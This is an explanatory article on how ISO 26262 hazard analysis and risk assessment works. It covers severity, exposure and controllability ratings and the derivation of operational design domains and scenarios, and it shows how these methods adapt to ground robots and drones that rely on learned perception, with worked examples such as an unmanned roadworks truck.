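# Hazard analysis and risk assessment for robots and drones that rely on learned perception

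## How the ISO 26262 hazard analysis works

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is a procedure used early in a machine's design to work out which of its possible misbehaviours could injure someone and how much care each one needs. Engineers list hazardous events, rate them and derive safety goals from them. The best-known version is in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Makers of ground robots and drones apply the same ideas to machines that have no driver on board and navigate with sensors and trained software. Much of the difficulty they meet comes from assumptions in the car version.

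### Origins and purpose

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) traces this kind of analysis to mid-twentieth-century aerospace and nuclear engineering, including NASA's crewed spaceflight programmes. Two techniques from that period are still in daily use. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer asks how each part or function can fail and follows the effect through the system. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Around the turn of the century, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles. According to *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems* (Becker, Brewer and colleagues), the car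 industry wanted its own version because vehicles were gaining software and electronically controlled machinery, which brought the risk of random hardware failures and of systematic failures caused by mistakes in the design or code.

The standard's full title is *Road vehicles – Functional safety*. The first edition (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2011) applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The current edition (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018) also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles. A third edition is in preparation, and the draft of its hardware part (ISO, *Road vehicles*) went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. In a project listing from the German standards body (DIN, *Road vehicles*), the title of Part 3, which contains the HARA, changes from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

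Every edition of ISO 26262 so far defines a hazard narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Harm means injury to people, so damage to the car alone does not count. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) concludes from these definitions that the standard implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. That assumption is reasonable for an airbag controller or an anti-lock brake.

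### From the item to the hazardous event

The analysis starts with the item, which is the system or function under study. ISO 26262 requires a description of what the item does in each operating mode, the environment it works in, the laws that apply, the known failures of similar products, and the item's boundary. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, adds that the system that implements an item must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator.

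A 2018 study of a generic steer-by-wire system by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is a good public example. In normal driving, no shaft joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. Sensors measure how far and how hard the driver turns the steering wheel, a control module computes an angle for the road wheels, and an electric motor turns them. The analysts drew the system boundary around those parts and recorded their assumptions about the rest: the brakes work, the tyres grip, and the driver is neither impaired nor distracted.

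For automated functions, the description also includes an operational design domain (ODD), which the companion standard ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". Abbaspour and colleagues give an ODD for an automatic emergency brake that covers urban roads, rural roads and highways, speeds from 10 to 150 km/h, day and night, and clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Traditionally, a human operator kept the machine within such limits, as a pilot does by staying out of extreme weather, but Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system has to enforce them itself. This includes responding safely when a sudden change in conditions pushes it outside them.

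Next, the engineers list the item's functions and ask how each could go wrong. They prompt themselves with guidewords, a technique from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). NHTSA used seven. Applied to a single function, sensing the torque on the steering wheel, they give results like these:

| Guideword | Malfunction | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Senses no torque | Unintended, insufficient or no steering |
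| More than intended | Senses more torque than the driver applies | Unintended steering |
| Less than intended | Senses less torque than the driver applies | Insufficient steering |
| Intermittent | Senses torque on and off | Intermittent response |
| Incorrect direction | Senses torque the wrong way round | Unintended steering |
| Not requested | Senses torque when the driver applies none | Unintended steering |
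| Locked function | Senses constant torque whatever the driver does | Unintended or insufficient steering |

The steer-by-wire system has 24 functions, and applying seven guidewords to each gives 168 pairs. Some pairs are meaningless and others can be read two ways, so the analysts ended up with 138 malfunctions. They judged 84 of these hazardous. The function "stores relevant data" had five malfunctions, none of them hazardous. NHTSA cautions that the list is not exhaustive, because it depends on how the analysts defined the functions, how they read the guidewords, and their judgement.

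Many different electronic faults have the same effect on the vehicle, so the 84 malfunctions lead to six vehicle-level hazards, including unintended sideways motion, insufficient sideways motion and complete loss of steering control.

Engineers cannot rate a hazard on its own, because the same malfunction is much more dangerous if it makes a car swerve into oncoming traffic than if the car swerves in an empty car park. They therefore combine each hazard with operating situations, and each combination that could hurt someone is a hazardous event. NHTSA described situations by speed (four bands), type of road (five) and whether pedestrians are present. This gives 40 combinations, some of which are impossible, such as very high speed in a car park, and the study worked with 14.

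### Rating the events

Each hazardous event receives three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
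| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Analysts can base severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). An event is rated S3 if it has a more than 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6. It is rated S2 if it has a more than 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 3 or higher but doesn't meet the threshold for S3.

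Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how likely a part is to fail. E4, for instance, covers situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time. For many situations, analysts can look up the class in standard tables, and Schildbach mentions those of the German automotive industry association as an example. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including passengers and bystanders, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. In practice, the rating mostly concerns an average driver with ordinary training.

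The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO 26262 prints a lookup table, and a sum reproduces it exactly. If no rating is zero, add the three class numbers:

- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level
- 9 gives ASIL C
- 8 gives ASIL B
- 7 gives ASIL A
- 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which asks for nothing beyond ordinary good engineering

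Any rating of zero also gives QM. Of the 36 combinations of nonzero classes, one gives ASIL D, three give C, six give B and eight give A. The other 18 give QM and need no special safety requirement. A hazard that could kill may be among them, because S3 with E1 and C1 adds up to 5.

The failure rate, which exposure leaves out, becomes a design requirement at this point. Engineers measure the rate of random hardware faults in "fit", where one fit is one fault in a billion hours of operation. According to Schildbach, the hardware behind an ASIL D goal may violate that goal at a rate of at most 10 fit, or once in 100 million hours. For ASIL C and B the target is 100 fit. The ASIL also determines how strictly the team must develop and check its software, which has no such rate because its errors are present from the start and don't come from random wear.

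### One event followed through

For example, NHTSA rates unintended sideways motion at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road as severity S3, because the likely crash is a head-on collision. It rates exposure E4 because drivers may spend more than a tenth of their driving time in such conditions. That is true of some drivers and far from true of others, which shows how much judgement a rating can involve. It rates controllability C3 because the driver can do little when the car steers itself into the opposite lane. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which makes the event ASIL D.

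Each hazard is assigned the highest ASIL found in any situation, and its safety goal gets the same level. NHTSA's goal is that the system shall "prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all vehicle operating conditions". It does not specify a component or technique. A companion goal is to provide the correct amount of steering within a number of seconds that the manufacturer sets.

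In a separate study of automated lane centering, NHTSA points out that the same sideways motion may warrant a lower ASIL when the brakes cause it, because the analyst then assumes that the driver still has working steering. If this changes the controllability rating from C3 to C2, the sum falls to 9, the level drops to ASIL C, and the hardware target loosens tenfold, from 10 fit to 100. A drop from E4 to E3 would have the same effect, since a step in any of the three ratings counts equally. But the lower level only helps if every other situation also comes out below ASIL D.

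Once the safety goal is set, the engineers decide how the item will meet it, usually by specifying what happens after a fault. NHTSA describes two designs. In the fail-safe design, the first electronic fault makes a clutch close and reconnect the steering column, so the driver can continue with mechanical steering. Mechanical steering is the safe state, the condition the machine can enter without unreasonable risk. A car with no steering column needs a fail-operational design, such as three controllers that compare outputs. If one disagrees, the other two can exclude it and steering continues.

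### Learned perception

The steer-by-wire system responds to a driver who can see the road, but an autonomous robot has to determine what is in front of it. It usually does this with learned perception, which is software that interprets sensor data using a model trained on examples.

A camera produces a grid of brightness and colour values. Nobody has written reliable rules that turn such a grid into "pedestrian, four metres ahead", so developers collect large numbers of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and adjust the numbers inside a model until its output matches the marks. When the resulting detector is given a new image, it draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The score is also a product of training, so a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine out of ten such boxes are right.

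Software then discards the boxes that score below a threshold and combines the rest, over time and across sensors, into a world model, a running record of nearby objects, their positions and their motion. The robot plans its path from that record. If a person is standing in the road but missing from the world model, the planner treats the road as clear.

The two errors that matter most are false negatives, where the system fails to report something that is there, and false positives, where it reports something that is not there. Lowering the detection threshold makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.45 to a pedestrian in dim light and 0.40 to a shadow on the tarmac. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot misses the pedestrian; with a threshold of 0.3, it brakes for both. A threshold of 0.42 would get both right here, but on another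 evening the shadow may score higher than the pedestrian, and no threshold would then detect the pedestrian without also detecting the shadow.

Abbaspour and colleagues applied HARA to both errors in an emergency braking system. "Obstacle not detected" leads to a frontal collision at highway speed and is rated ASIL D. "False obstacle detected" leads to unnecessary full braking, with a possible rear-end collision, and is rated ASIL C. By the sum rule, one of the three ratings must be one class lower for the false obstacle than for the missed one. A language model produced the ratings under a safety engineer's supervision, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a definitive assessment of the risk. They do show that false alarms also affect safety, and that a designer cannot make the system safe simply by lowering the detection threshold.

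Errors can also enter after detection. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following an articulated bus. The robotaxi detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and disregarded the rear half, which the robotaxi then drove into. Even a flawless detector would leave gaps in the world model, because sensors have limited range, objects block one another from view, and some radar pulses never produce a return.

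### What the car version takes for granted

Controllability ratings assume a driver who can intervene. That assumption is already weaker for vehicles that steer and control their speed while a human supervises. In its lane-centering study, NHTSA found it necessary to analyse such vehicles twice, once with an attentive driver and once with a distracted one. In one experiment the study cites, a distracted driver took about 0.7 seconds to respond to a warning by steering. Other studies suggest it takes something like 10 seconds for a driver's attention to return to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and nearly 280 metres in 10 seconds. With nobody at the wheel, as Schildbach notes, the rating generally rises to C3, so it no longer distinguishes between hazards.

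To rate exposure, engineers need statistics on how the machine is used. Car engineers can consult tables because people have driven cars on public roads for over a century, in much the same way everywhere. The maker of a new pavement robot or inspection drone has few such statistics, and customers may use the machine in ways the maker never considered.

According to Schildbach, a tacit assumption of ISO 26262 is that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle in a safe state. This holds for cruise control, because the driver takes over, but not for a multirotor drone in flight, which falls if its motors stop. Even a stationary vehicle can create a hazard. In San Francisco, robotaxis that stopped because they could not handle a situation have blocked emergency crews. Koopman and Widen report at least 55 cases of interference of various kinds there, a count later raised to 74.

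For learned perception, the most important assumption in ISO 26262 is that hazards come from faults. A detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun while running exactly as its developers built it, with no hardware fault. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In the lane-centering study, which was confined to ISO 26262, analysts applied the guidewords to the function "detect left lane markings", obtained seven malfunctions, and judged all seven hazardous. They then looked for causes only in the electronics, because NHTSA had placed perception failures and poor lighting outside the study's scope.

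## Listing operating environments and building scenarios

NHTSA's steer-by-wire analysts needed only 14 situations because they could leave most details of the surroundings to a human driver. A robot that navigates on its own has to cope with things such as low sun, wet leaves, washing lines and dogs, and its analysts have to decide which of these to include.

### Writing down the operating conditions

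An ODD can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. In practice, engineers split these conditions into attributes and list the values each attribute may take. An invented example for a delivery drone might look like this:

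| Attribute | Allowed values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | High sun, low sun, diffuse daylight, twilight, lit night, unlit night | 6 |
| Weather | Dry, drizzle, rain, light snow, mist | 5 |
| Surface below | Short grass, long grass, paving, gravel, bare soil, decking, flat roof, water | 8 |
| Nearest obstacle | None, wall, tree, pole, overhead wire, washing line, fence, parasol, parked vehicle, another drone | 10 |
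| Flight phase | Take-off, cruise, parcel drop, landing | 4 |
| Bystanders | None, adults only, children present | 3 |

Some conditions are easier to state as limits, such as gusts of up to 10 metres per second. For a pavement robot, it also helps to write down what the ODD excludes:

| Attribute | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Pavement, pedestrian zone, signal-controlled crossing | Cycle lane, any other part of the road |
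| Surface | Paving, asphalt, packed gravel | Ice, loose sand, steps |
| Slope | Up to 8% | Steeper than 8% |
| Lighting | Daylight, street-lit night | Unlit night |
| People and animals | Adults, children, wheelchair users, dogs on leads | Dense crowds |

An exclusion only works if the robot can recognise the condition. A robot that can't detect ice will drive onto it even if the table excludes ice. Exclusions are easier to enforce in a warehouse because the operator controls the building and can set the lighting, keep the floor dry and admit only trained staff.

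Lists of values don't record how the attributes affect one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which holds the attributes and their ranges, and an ontology, which holds the relations between them. A car's minimum turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. For the pavement robot, the ontology might contain a rule that halves the robot's top speed on wet paving. Christensen and colleagues consider many such relations almost impossible to define in advance, especially those that depend on the weather.

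Engineers must also choose a level of detail. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) arrange labels for weather, road type and manoeuvres in trees, as part of a scheme to approve automated vehicles in Singapore. Labels on the same level exclude one another, and each level down is more specific, so "rain" could branch into "light rain" and "heavy rain". An analyst can use the coarse label and go down a level only where the difference matters.

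### Scenes, situations and scenarios

A table of values doesn't describe anything happening. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, gave separate meanings to three words that engineers had used loosely:

- A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the fixed scenery, everything that moves or could move, and the state of each actor.
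- A situation is what one actor has to take into account at that moment to choose its next action, given its goals.
- A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, linked by actions and events.

Their example is an automated car that approaches a junction alongside a cyclist on a separate cycle lane. The cyclist is part of the scene whatever the car does next, but may be irrelevant to the car's situation if the car is going straight on and the cyclist cannot leave the lane. If the car is about to turn right across the cycle lane, the cyclist is very relevant. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), ISO 21448 has since standardised the terms scene and scenario.

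Ulbrich and colleagues add that a scene can be complete and correct only in simulation, because any description of a real scene is some observer's partial view. When an analyst writes "a child is standing by the gate", the sentence describes the actual scene, but the drone acts on its world model, which may not include the child. The model may also represent the child as part of the scenery, since perception systems could not reliably tell a motionless pedestrian from a statue when they wrote. They note that many systems ignore measurements that fit none of the object types their designers planned for, even though these measurements may matter for safety.

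The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 blurs the terms "situation" and "scenario" by defining an "operational situation" as a scenario. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), a study of an unmanned roadworks vehicle, uses "operational scenario" instead, because a hazard analysis needs to view events from outside the vehicle rather than from the vehicle's own perspective.

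Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three levels of detail. For the delivery drone, they could look like this:

- **Functional:** at twilight, the drone lowers a parcel onto a lawn while a child runs towards it.
- **Logical:** the child starts 3 to 15 metres away and runs at 1 to 5 metres per second, and the drone hovers at 2 to 10 metres.
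- **Concrete:** the child starts 6 metres away and runs at 3 metres per second, and the drone hovers at 4 metres.

In the concrete scenario, the child reaches the parcel in two seconds. A single snapshot would not show whether the drone can react by then, because that depends on how quickly it can detect the child and stop the winch.

The functional version is quick to write but may be too vague to rate, while the number of concrete versions is unlimited. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes choosing a suitable level for hazard analysis as an open challenge. The scenarios must also go beyond normal use. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) points out that operational situations include foreseeable misuse, which for the drone could mean a customer who grabs the parcel before the winch releases it.

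### Starting from the surroundings

An analysis that starts from a machine's functions may miss objects in its surroundings, such as a washing line, that nobody has thought to list. A team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory discovered this problem in 2011. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes their study of a proposed robot waiter, which would take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. The team broke this job into tasks and applied six guidewords developed for software: omission, commission (doing something when it isn't wanted), early, late, coarse error and subtle error.

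The team held six sessions between April and June 2011 and found plausible hazards, such as an arm moving to the wrong place over the bar and knocking over other drinks, or a weak grip letting a cup slip. But the discussion kept shifting from the guidewords to what might be in the room. A robot that crosses the room too fast could hit a chair or a child, and the team could not judge the severity without knowing which. The guidewords helped the team find internal errors but did not prompt anyone to think of the child. The only outside objects that came up were those already in the job description.

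Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that a robot has mission tasks, which belong to its job, and non-mission tasks, which it needs to exist safely in a place. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, later gave examples of what a robot waiter might encounter outside its job, including a hole in the floor, a child who isn't ordering anything and a guide dog. Designers of driverless trains and industrial machines largely avoid such encounters by closing off the surroundings or keeping a human supervisor. An autonomous robot in a café has neither protection, and the Bristol team suspected that non-mission tasks could make up most of what it has to do.

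Their alternative, environmental survey hazard analysis, applies guidewords to the surroundings. The examples here come from a later study of a care home:

| Group | Guidewords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, surfaces and features; ambient conditions; other | Staircase, polished tiles, full-height mirror |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, line, surface, volume (immovable, movable or moving) | Lamp, appliance cable, spilt beads, trolley |
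| Agents | Automatic systems, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robot, guide dog, child playing with the robot |

The team grouped hazards under the headings point, line, surface and volume because nobody can list everything in the world, but anything a robot perceives has some shape. For each object, the analysts write down how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what would happen as a result and which safety measures might help.

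People outside the team first tried the method at a workshop in September 2011. Four of them spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They noted that liquid or broken glass on the floor could make the robot slip and fall, and that it could fall at a doorstep and hit someone. The earlier analysis had treated a drink on the floor as a consequence of the robot's own errors, such as a weak grip on the cup, while the survey treated the wet floor as a possible cause of an accident. The earlier analysis had left out the doorstep because the designers assumed a flat floor and none of the robot's tasks involved a step.

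A second workshop group considered a search-and-rescue robot and identified hazards such as burning rooms and the edge of a vertical drop. In 2012, a master's student applied the method to a robot that guides elderly people around a care home, which was the most extensive application up to then. The student found, among other things, that the robot might mistake a staircase for a wall.

The trials are weak evidence that the survey finds more hazards overall, since nobody counted what each method found and missed. The workshop participants needed the developers' help to complete the worksheet. The student brainstormed the contents of a care home without surveying a real one, and the rescue study was difficult because none of the researchers knew enough about rescue work. Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that the guidewords lack a formal proof of completeness. Still, four people in an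 afternoon session identified the doorstep and the wet floor, which are reasonable concerns in a café.

Even a complete set of headings would not guarantee a complete list of objects. A washing line belongs under "Line", but an analyst will list it only if they have seen one in a garden. Developers of learned perception can also compare the survey's results with their training images. If the survey lists guide dogs and the images contain none, Harper and Caleb-Solly would expect a similar gap in the trained system's behaviour.

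### Counting the combinations

The drone's six attributes have 6, 5, 8, 10, 4 and 3 values, which makes 28,800 possible combinations. If the analysts apply ten guidewords to a single function, such as "detect obstacles", in every combination, their worksheet has 288,000 rows. At five minutes a row, filling it in would take one person 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. A language model could draft the rows faster, but someone would have to check them.

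Analysts can remove combinations that make no sense. NHTSA cut its 40 situations to 14 this way, but cutting the drone's list by the same proportion would still leave about 100,000 rows. Hawkins reports that brainstorming, checklists and FMEA, which ISO 26262 suggests for finding hazards, have not been particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

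Software testers have a similar problem, and one solution is pairwise coverage. They choose a set of cases in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. The drone's table contains 523 such pairs of values, and each case covers 15 of them. The set needs at least 80 cases, because the ten obstacles and eight surfaces form 80 pairs and each case can contain only one of these. With ten guidewords, 80 cases make 800 rows, which one person could finish in about two weeks.

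Pairwise coverage can miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once. Suppose the drone's camera detects a wire over water in ordinary light and a wire over grass in low sun, but misses a wire over water in low sun because of the glare. A pairwise set must include low sun with a wire, low sun over water, and a wire over water, but it can cover these pairs in three separate cases. None of those cases would reveal the hazard, because none combines all three conditions.

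The table contains 3,924 combinations of three values. Each case covers 20 of them, so 80 cases cover at most 1,600, or 41%. Covering them all would take at least 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 cases. Testers often accept covering every pair of values because many faults in conventional software depend on only one or two inputs. A trained detector responds to the whole image, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on so few factors. Cases built from the table cannot include a value that nobody listed, and the table does not distinguish a child running towards the drone from one walking away.

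### How fine divisions lower the rating

A detailed list can also make a machine look safer than it is. Under the time-based guidance in ISO 26262, a situation is rated E4 if it takes up more than 10% of operating time, E3 if it takes up 1% to 10%, and E2 or lower if it takes up less. Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle spends 20% of its operating time on streets where people cross, which is E4, and analysts rate a failure to detect a pedestrian there as S3 and C3. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

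Another analyst might divide the same streets by lighting and weather:

| Division | Share of time per situation | Exposure | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One situation | 20% | E4 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Ten situations | 2% | E3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Forty situations | 0.5% | E2 | 8 | ASIL B |

The vehicle, the streets and the pedestrians are the same in every row. Assigning each safety goal the highest ASIL found in any situation doesn't help, because the highest in the second row is ASIL C. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, estimates that dropping from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort, so a team has an incentive to prefer the finer list even if it doesn't mean to cheat.

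The remedy is to group all the situations in which the failure would cause equally severe harm that is equally hard to avoid, add up the time they take, and only then assign the exposure class. Ten situations of 2% each add up to 20%, which restores E4 and ASIL D. ISO 26262 also requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail in their list does not inappropriately lower the ASIL.

The fine divisions are still useful for judging severity and controllability. Suppose the failure could kill in only three of the ten situations, and the vehicle moves slowly enough in the other seven for the harm to be rated S2. The three deadly situations take up 6% of the time, which gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. All ten cause at least S2 harm and take up 20% of the time, which gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Both sums give ASIL C, and the lower level is justified here because the harm is less severe in seven of the situations.

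Analysts can make a similar mistake by lowering the exposure class once for each of several conditions that tend to occur together. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a simple rule-based baseline that lowers exposure only once when both of its conditions for doing so are present. This is a crude fix, and the baseline did worse on exposure than every language-model configuration in the benchmark.

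Exposure can also refer to how often a situation occurs instead of how long it lasts, and Krisper warns that switching between the two can change the rating. For example, a drone might make 30 deliveries in ten hours of flying and spend 20 seconds of each lowering a parcel near people. By duration, that is 600 seconds out of 36,000, or 1.7%, which gives E3. By frequency, the situation occurs on every delivery flight, which gives E4. Duration makes sense for a motor that could fail at any moment, because the failure endangers those people only if it happens during the 20 seconds. Frequency makes more sense for a detector that misses children in dark coats, because the weakness is present every time the drone arrives.

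### Deriving the conditions from data

Where experts cannot write a good table, recordings of the machine or its predecessors may help. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded state as a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as speed or distance. Around each point they place a smooth bump, called a kernel, with a value of 1 at the point that falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, they combine the values of all N bumps into a single score:

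α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby recordings contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Bumps are wider where recordings lie close together and narrower around isolated ones, so a stray recording does not bring a large region into the ODD.

The developers set the threshold using valid recordings they have held back. They might choose a threshold that gives a new valid state at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD, provided that new states follow the same pattern as the held-back ones. If they also have examples of states outside the ODD, the method shrinks the most influential bumps until the score at each of those states is below a fixed limit.

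The main test case was ACAS X, a system under development to keep aircraft from colliding. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 states for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. The true operational design domain (ODD) was known, so they checked their version against it on a million test states for each component. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. Accepting every state would have given 79% for the vertical component and 74% for the horizontal one.

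The method also rejected many valid states. With the threshold set to limit false rejections to 10%, it accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% limit applies to states that resemble the recordings, and many of the test states came from parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

In another test, the researchers treated one region of the vertical data as forbidden. The smallest convex shape enclosing the remaining recordings wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2% of them, and 0.55% when it also used examples of forbidden states.

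The method's guarantees are weak for conditions absent from the data. The limit on the score holds only at the forbidden states developers have recorded, so an unsafe region with no recorded examples may still end up inside the ODD if it lies close to valid recordings. Valid conditions far from any recording stay outside. Unsafe conditions that appear among the valid recordings count as inside, because the method measures data density, not safety. The method also cannot supply a missing attribute. If nobody recorded the angle of the sun, the derived ODD will not distinguish low sun from high sun, however many flights it draws on. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the derived region approaches the true one as data accumulate, but they did not test what happens when conditions change between development and operation. They recommend the method as a supplement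 to expert judgement.

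## Adapting the risk ratings to ground robots

After writing down the scenarios, engineers rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Of the three, controllability changes most when a vehicle has nobody on board, because only people nearby can avoid the harm, such as a motorist in the next lane or a pedestrian who steps aside. Severity includes injuries to occupants only if the robot hits an occupied vehicle, and exposure depends on the robot's working routine. Two published analyses, of a roadworks truck and of delivery vans in a depot, show how these changes affect the results.

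### A roadworks truck with no driver

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* prints its ratings in full. The vehicle is a truck that drives along the hard shoulder of a German motorway behind slow-moving roadworks to protect the workers. A group of manufacturers, universities and road authorities planned to run it without a driver at 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. It has four operating modes:

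| Mode | What the truck does |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person drives it normally, for example to the worksite |
| Safe Halt | It stands still, either between other modes or because it has reached the limits of its design |
| Follow | It stays about 90 metres behind the work vehicle and uses its sensors to track that vehicle and the lane markings |
| Coupled | It stays about 10 metres behind to pass motorway entries and exits, relying mainly on motion data that the work vehicle sends by radio |

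The team repeated the analysis several times, revising it in two ways. The first, which they call item refinement, changes the vehicle's functions, usually by narrowing them. For example, the original plan let the truck move into the right-hand lane to get round obstacles, but the team dropped this manoeuvre because it was too difficult for the project's budget. The second, safety refinement, keeps the functions the same and divides the hazardous events more precisely, until engineers can build a system that meets each safety goal.

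An early safety goal was that the truck must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder. In the worst case, a fault turns the wheels as far as they will go and the truck swings across the motorway too fast for anyone to avoid it. That made the goal ASIL D, and the rating applied to every component involved, including the perception system that finds the markings. The team then separated steering errors beyond a specified limit from errors within it:

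| Malfunction | Who is in the right-hand lane | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers beyond the limit | Any traffic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Drifts over the marking, within the limit | Car | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Drifts over the marking, within the limit | Truck in a convoy | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |

Within the limit, the truck drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, so it takes 2.5 seconds to move one metre. A car driver can see this and brake. A truck driver in a convoy gets less warning because the truck in front blocks the view, but the team expected the two vehicles to touch only slightly. A new goal of keeping the steering within its limits took over the ASIL D rating, and the goal about the markings fell to ASIL B. This is a good trade because enforcing the limits only requires comparing the steering angle and its rate of change with fixed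 numbers, which is much easier to build and check to ASIL D than a system that recognises painted lines.

The final list has 17 safety goals, and some of the most demanding apply when a person is driving. The automation can operate the brakes and steering, so a fault in it could make the truck swerve or lock its wheels on the way to the worksite. Both events are rated ASIL D. The display that shows the truck's mode needs ASIL A, because an operator who wrongly believes the truck is in Safe Halt may let it roll into an entry lane. The project's experts had underestimated how much work the display and the control logic would need.

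### Is QM enough for obstacle detection?

The team rated a failure to react to an obstacle as only QM. In the more dangerous of two cases, someone has stopped on the hard shoulder and is standing between their vehicle and the approaching truck. The team chose S2 because the truck is slow enough that they expected severe but not fatal injuries. They chose E2 because obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and a vehicle rarely stops in the gap between the truck and the work vehicle. They chose C1 because a person can step aside. These ratings sum to 5, which gives QM. In the other case, the people are still inside their vehicle and can do little to avoid the collision (C3), but the team expected the bodywork to protect them from injury (S0), which also gives QM.

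At 12 km/h, the truck covers 3.3 metres per second. Someone who notices it 10 metres away has three seconds, which is enough for a healthy adult. But a motorist who is kneeling to change a wheel may not hear the truck over the traffic, and an injured one may be unable to move. Neither of the team's two cases covers such a person. Changing the ratings shows how much this matters:

| Assumption | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
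|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | QM |
| Most people can still avoid the truck | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | QM |
| The person cannot avoid the truck | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | ASIL A |
| The person cannot avoid it and may die | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

The exposure rating is also debatable. ISO 26262 suggests E3 for situations that arise once a month or more, so E2 is right only if vehicles stop in the gap much less often than they stop on the hard shoulder in general. With E3, the sum in every row rises by one, and only the first row remains QM. But people who cannot move are a small share of those on the hard shoulder, and an analyst could justify E1 for them. If the injury may be fatal, the sum is still 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A.

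The published rating therefore relies too much on bystanders. It tolerates an error of one class in controllability but not of two, and the team acknowledges basing severity and controllability purely on expert judgement. The problem is worse away from motorways. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) evaluates service robots in a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass, and warns that most industrial safety standards implicitly assume healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. Children and elderly people may not know that a robot is dangerous and may be unable to get out of its way.

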